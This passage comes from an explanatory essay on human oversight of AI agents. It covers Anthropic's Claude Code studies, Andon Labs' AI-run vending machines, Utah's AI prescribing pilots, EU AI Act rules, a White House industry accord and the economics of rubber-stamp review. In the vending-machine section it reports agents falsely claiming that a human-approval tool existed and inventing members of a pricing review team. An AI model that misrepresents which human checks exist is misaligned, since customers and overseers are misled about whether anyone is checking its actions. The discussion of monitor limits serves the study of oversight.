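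Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. The jc-aiwiki summary of the study gives an interruption rate of 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people also interrupt agents to add a detail or change their minds, so the rate doesn't show how much harm the interruptions prevent.

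gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could have fallen because the agent needed less correction or because people were paying less attention. Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, would help separate the two explanations.

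On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Relying on the agent to ask saves people effort, but someone has to be there to answer. It also can't catch every mistake, because an agent that is confident in a bad decision has no reason to ask, as in the off-switch game.

### What happened in AI-run shops?

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. By August, its partner in the project, Andon Labs, had installed seven AI-run vending machines in company offices. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had made more than $14,000 in sales but no meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

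The agents were often too generous. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When somebody asked whether these offers made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. A single question prevented a large loss, but it came from a person who happened to notice the offers. Customers tried to trick the agents almost every day, and other shops gave them little competition, so competition isn't needed to explain these failures.

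Staff read almost all of the conversations with customers but couldn't read everything the agents wrote to themselves and to each other. Andon Labs used other AI models to look for obvious misconduct in short stretches of that text, but these models often lacked the context to tell whether an agent's claim was true. Requiring human approval before an action worked well in at least one case, when a person blocked an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a customer who was only pretending to have the money.

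Relying on staff to be available worked less well when they didn't answer. In one shop, customers wanted refunds that only staff could issue, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The agent acting as chief executive called the delay a "nuclear payment apocalypse crisis" and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. Maria might need a deputy for when she is away, or a rule for what the agent should do until she returns.

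Agents can also falsely suggest that people are checking them. One agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to prepare Amazon orders with a tool that paused for a human to click the final button, but no such tool existed. Another told a worried customer that a pricing team reviewed every change, and invented names for four of its members. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether a human check exists should therefore ask the person supposed to carry it out.

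These models are now old, and later ones are much better at making money. Andon Labs saw none of its agents refuse maintenance or shutdown, so the staff could still stop them, but the staff's main difficulty was knowing when to do so.

### Can a careful minority protect everyone else?

Customers can do some of the checking themselves. Suppose a false delivery date earns a shop an extra $2 per customer, and each customer who disputes the payment costs it $40. The shop loses money by lying if more than 5% of customers dispute the payment. As long as the shop's agent can't tell which customers will do so, they protect all the others. If it can identify them from past complaints, it can be honest with them and lie to everyone else.

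A minority of careful agents can also influence the rest. In the game between two countries' AI systems, waiting for human approval was the better choice if the rival had more than a one in three chance of waiting too. If many agents meet at random to play that game and more than a third of them always wait, waiting is the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do.

If fewer than a third of the agents wait, they earn less than those that act, so their owners have a reason to replace them. A government or a large company could keep them in use by having them make its own purchases. But the share of agents that must wait grows with the reward for acting first, and if that reward is high enough, only a penalty or a shared deadline will help.

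### How Utah reduces human review in stages

Utah is testing how much doctors can reduce their role in prescribing. In a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
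| 1 | 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Review prescriptions each day, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample of prescriptions each week |

Strict rules limit what can go wrong as review becomes lighter. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, can't prescribe pills and doesn't handle severe acne.

The early stages should reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 is harmful and each patient receives a single prescription, the chance of at least one harmful case is about 10% among the first 100 patients and about 39% among the next 500. Even if physicians find no harm among the 500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can kill.

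Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, because two good doctors may choose different creams, and a tired one may approve a bad choice. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical adviser, so the review isn't fully independent. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. That leaves little money to pay doctors. If a rival offered a cheaper service, Nolla would have a reason to keep its weekly sample small.

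An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, carries more risk. Its AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and later a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

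In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started an independent review. Even so, physicians disagreed with about one recommended renewal in 11, which is a good reason not to move to reviewing only a 10% sample yet. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the pilot, according to the reply from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

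### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under its *Article 14*, people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

This requirement does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The National Law Review lists hiring, education, credit and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. Ordering and pricing kettles is not one of these uses, so Maria would probably face the rules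 only if her agent also screened job applicants.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will overcome it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent. They would catch fewer if each relied on the other to be careful, much as agents in teams did until one was given the job of checking.

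Other laws can penalise a business for what its agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about discounted fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under the Utah statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a company that breaks the law or the terms of its pilot can be removed from the pilot and face civil and criminal penalties, and the state accepts no liability.

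Insurance can help victims but also weaken deterrence. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK. A patient harmed by the AI can therefore collect money even if the company has little. But if an insurer pays the whole $50,000 penalty in the deterrence example, the company loses nothing by cutting corners unless the insurer inspects its work or raises its premiums.

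### Will the White House accord's auditors be a real check?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

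In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

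Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In the deterrence calculation, no number of inspections is enough if the penalty is zero. A company could still lose customers or investors if they heard about a bad audit, but under the accord the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. Companies also choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client that can replace them.

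The accord doesn't cover every competitor either. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, which would allow penalties and bind companies that refused to sign.

### Would a rule for everyone remove the cost of keeping people involved?

Suppose careful human review adds $2 to the $20 cost of selling a kettle. If only Maria pays for it, David can undercut her and take all her customers. A law requiring both shops to do it removes nearly all of Maria's disadvantage, but the competitive price is then about $22 instead of $20. With the demand used earlier for the kettle market, sales across the town fall from 80 a week to 76, leaving four households a week without a kettle.

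The shops may then compete to comply as cheaply as possible. If David pays someone to click "approve" without looking, his review might cost ten cents per kettle, and he could again take Maria's customers. A rule that only requires approval would therefore reward rubber-stamping.

Regulators could test reviewers the way Anthropic did, by planting harmful orders among the real ones. If reviewers had to catch at least five of ten planted orders to pass, one who catches 80% of harmful orders would pass more than 99% of the time, and one who catches 15% would fail about 99% of the time. A fine for failing would make careful review cheaper than careless review, as long as reviewers couldn't tell which orders were planted.

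The rule also has to cover everyone who sells to the town, wherever they are based. Otherwise, an AI-run shop in another country could sell kettles for $20. Governments may also weaken a rule to help their own firms compete with foreign ones. The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules, but Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the language around the change also included "protecting Europe's competitiveness". There was still pressure to relax the rules even though they applied to every European company.

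A law that insists on human approval could also make customers pay more for worse protection if software catches 89% of dangerous actions and people catch 13.6%. Software could instead do the routine checking while people decide the cases it flags, inspect its work and keep the power to shut the agent down. This would protect customers, but it would employ far fewer reviewers than having people approve every action.
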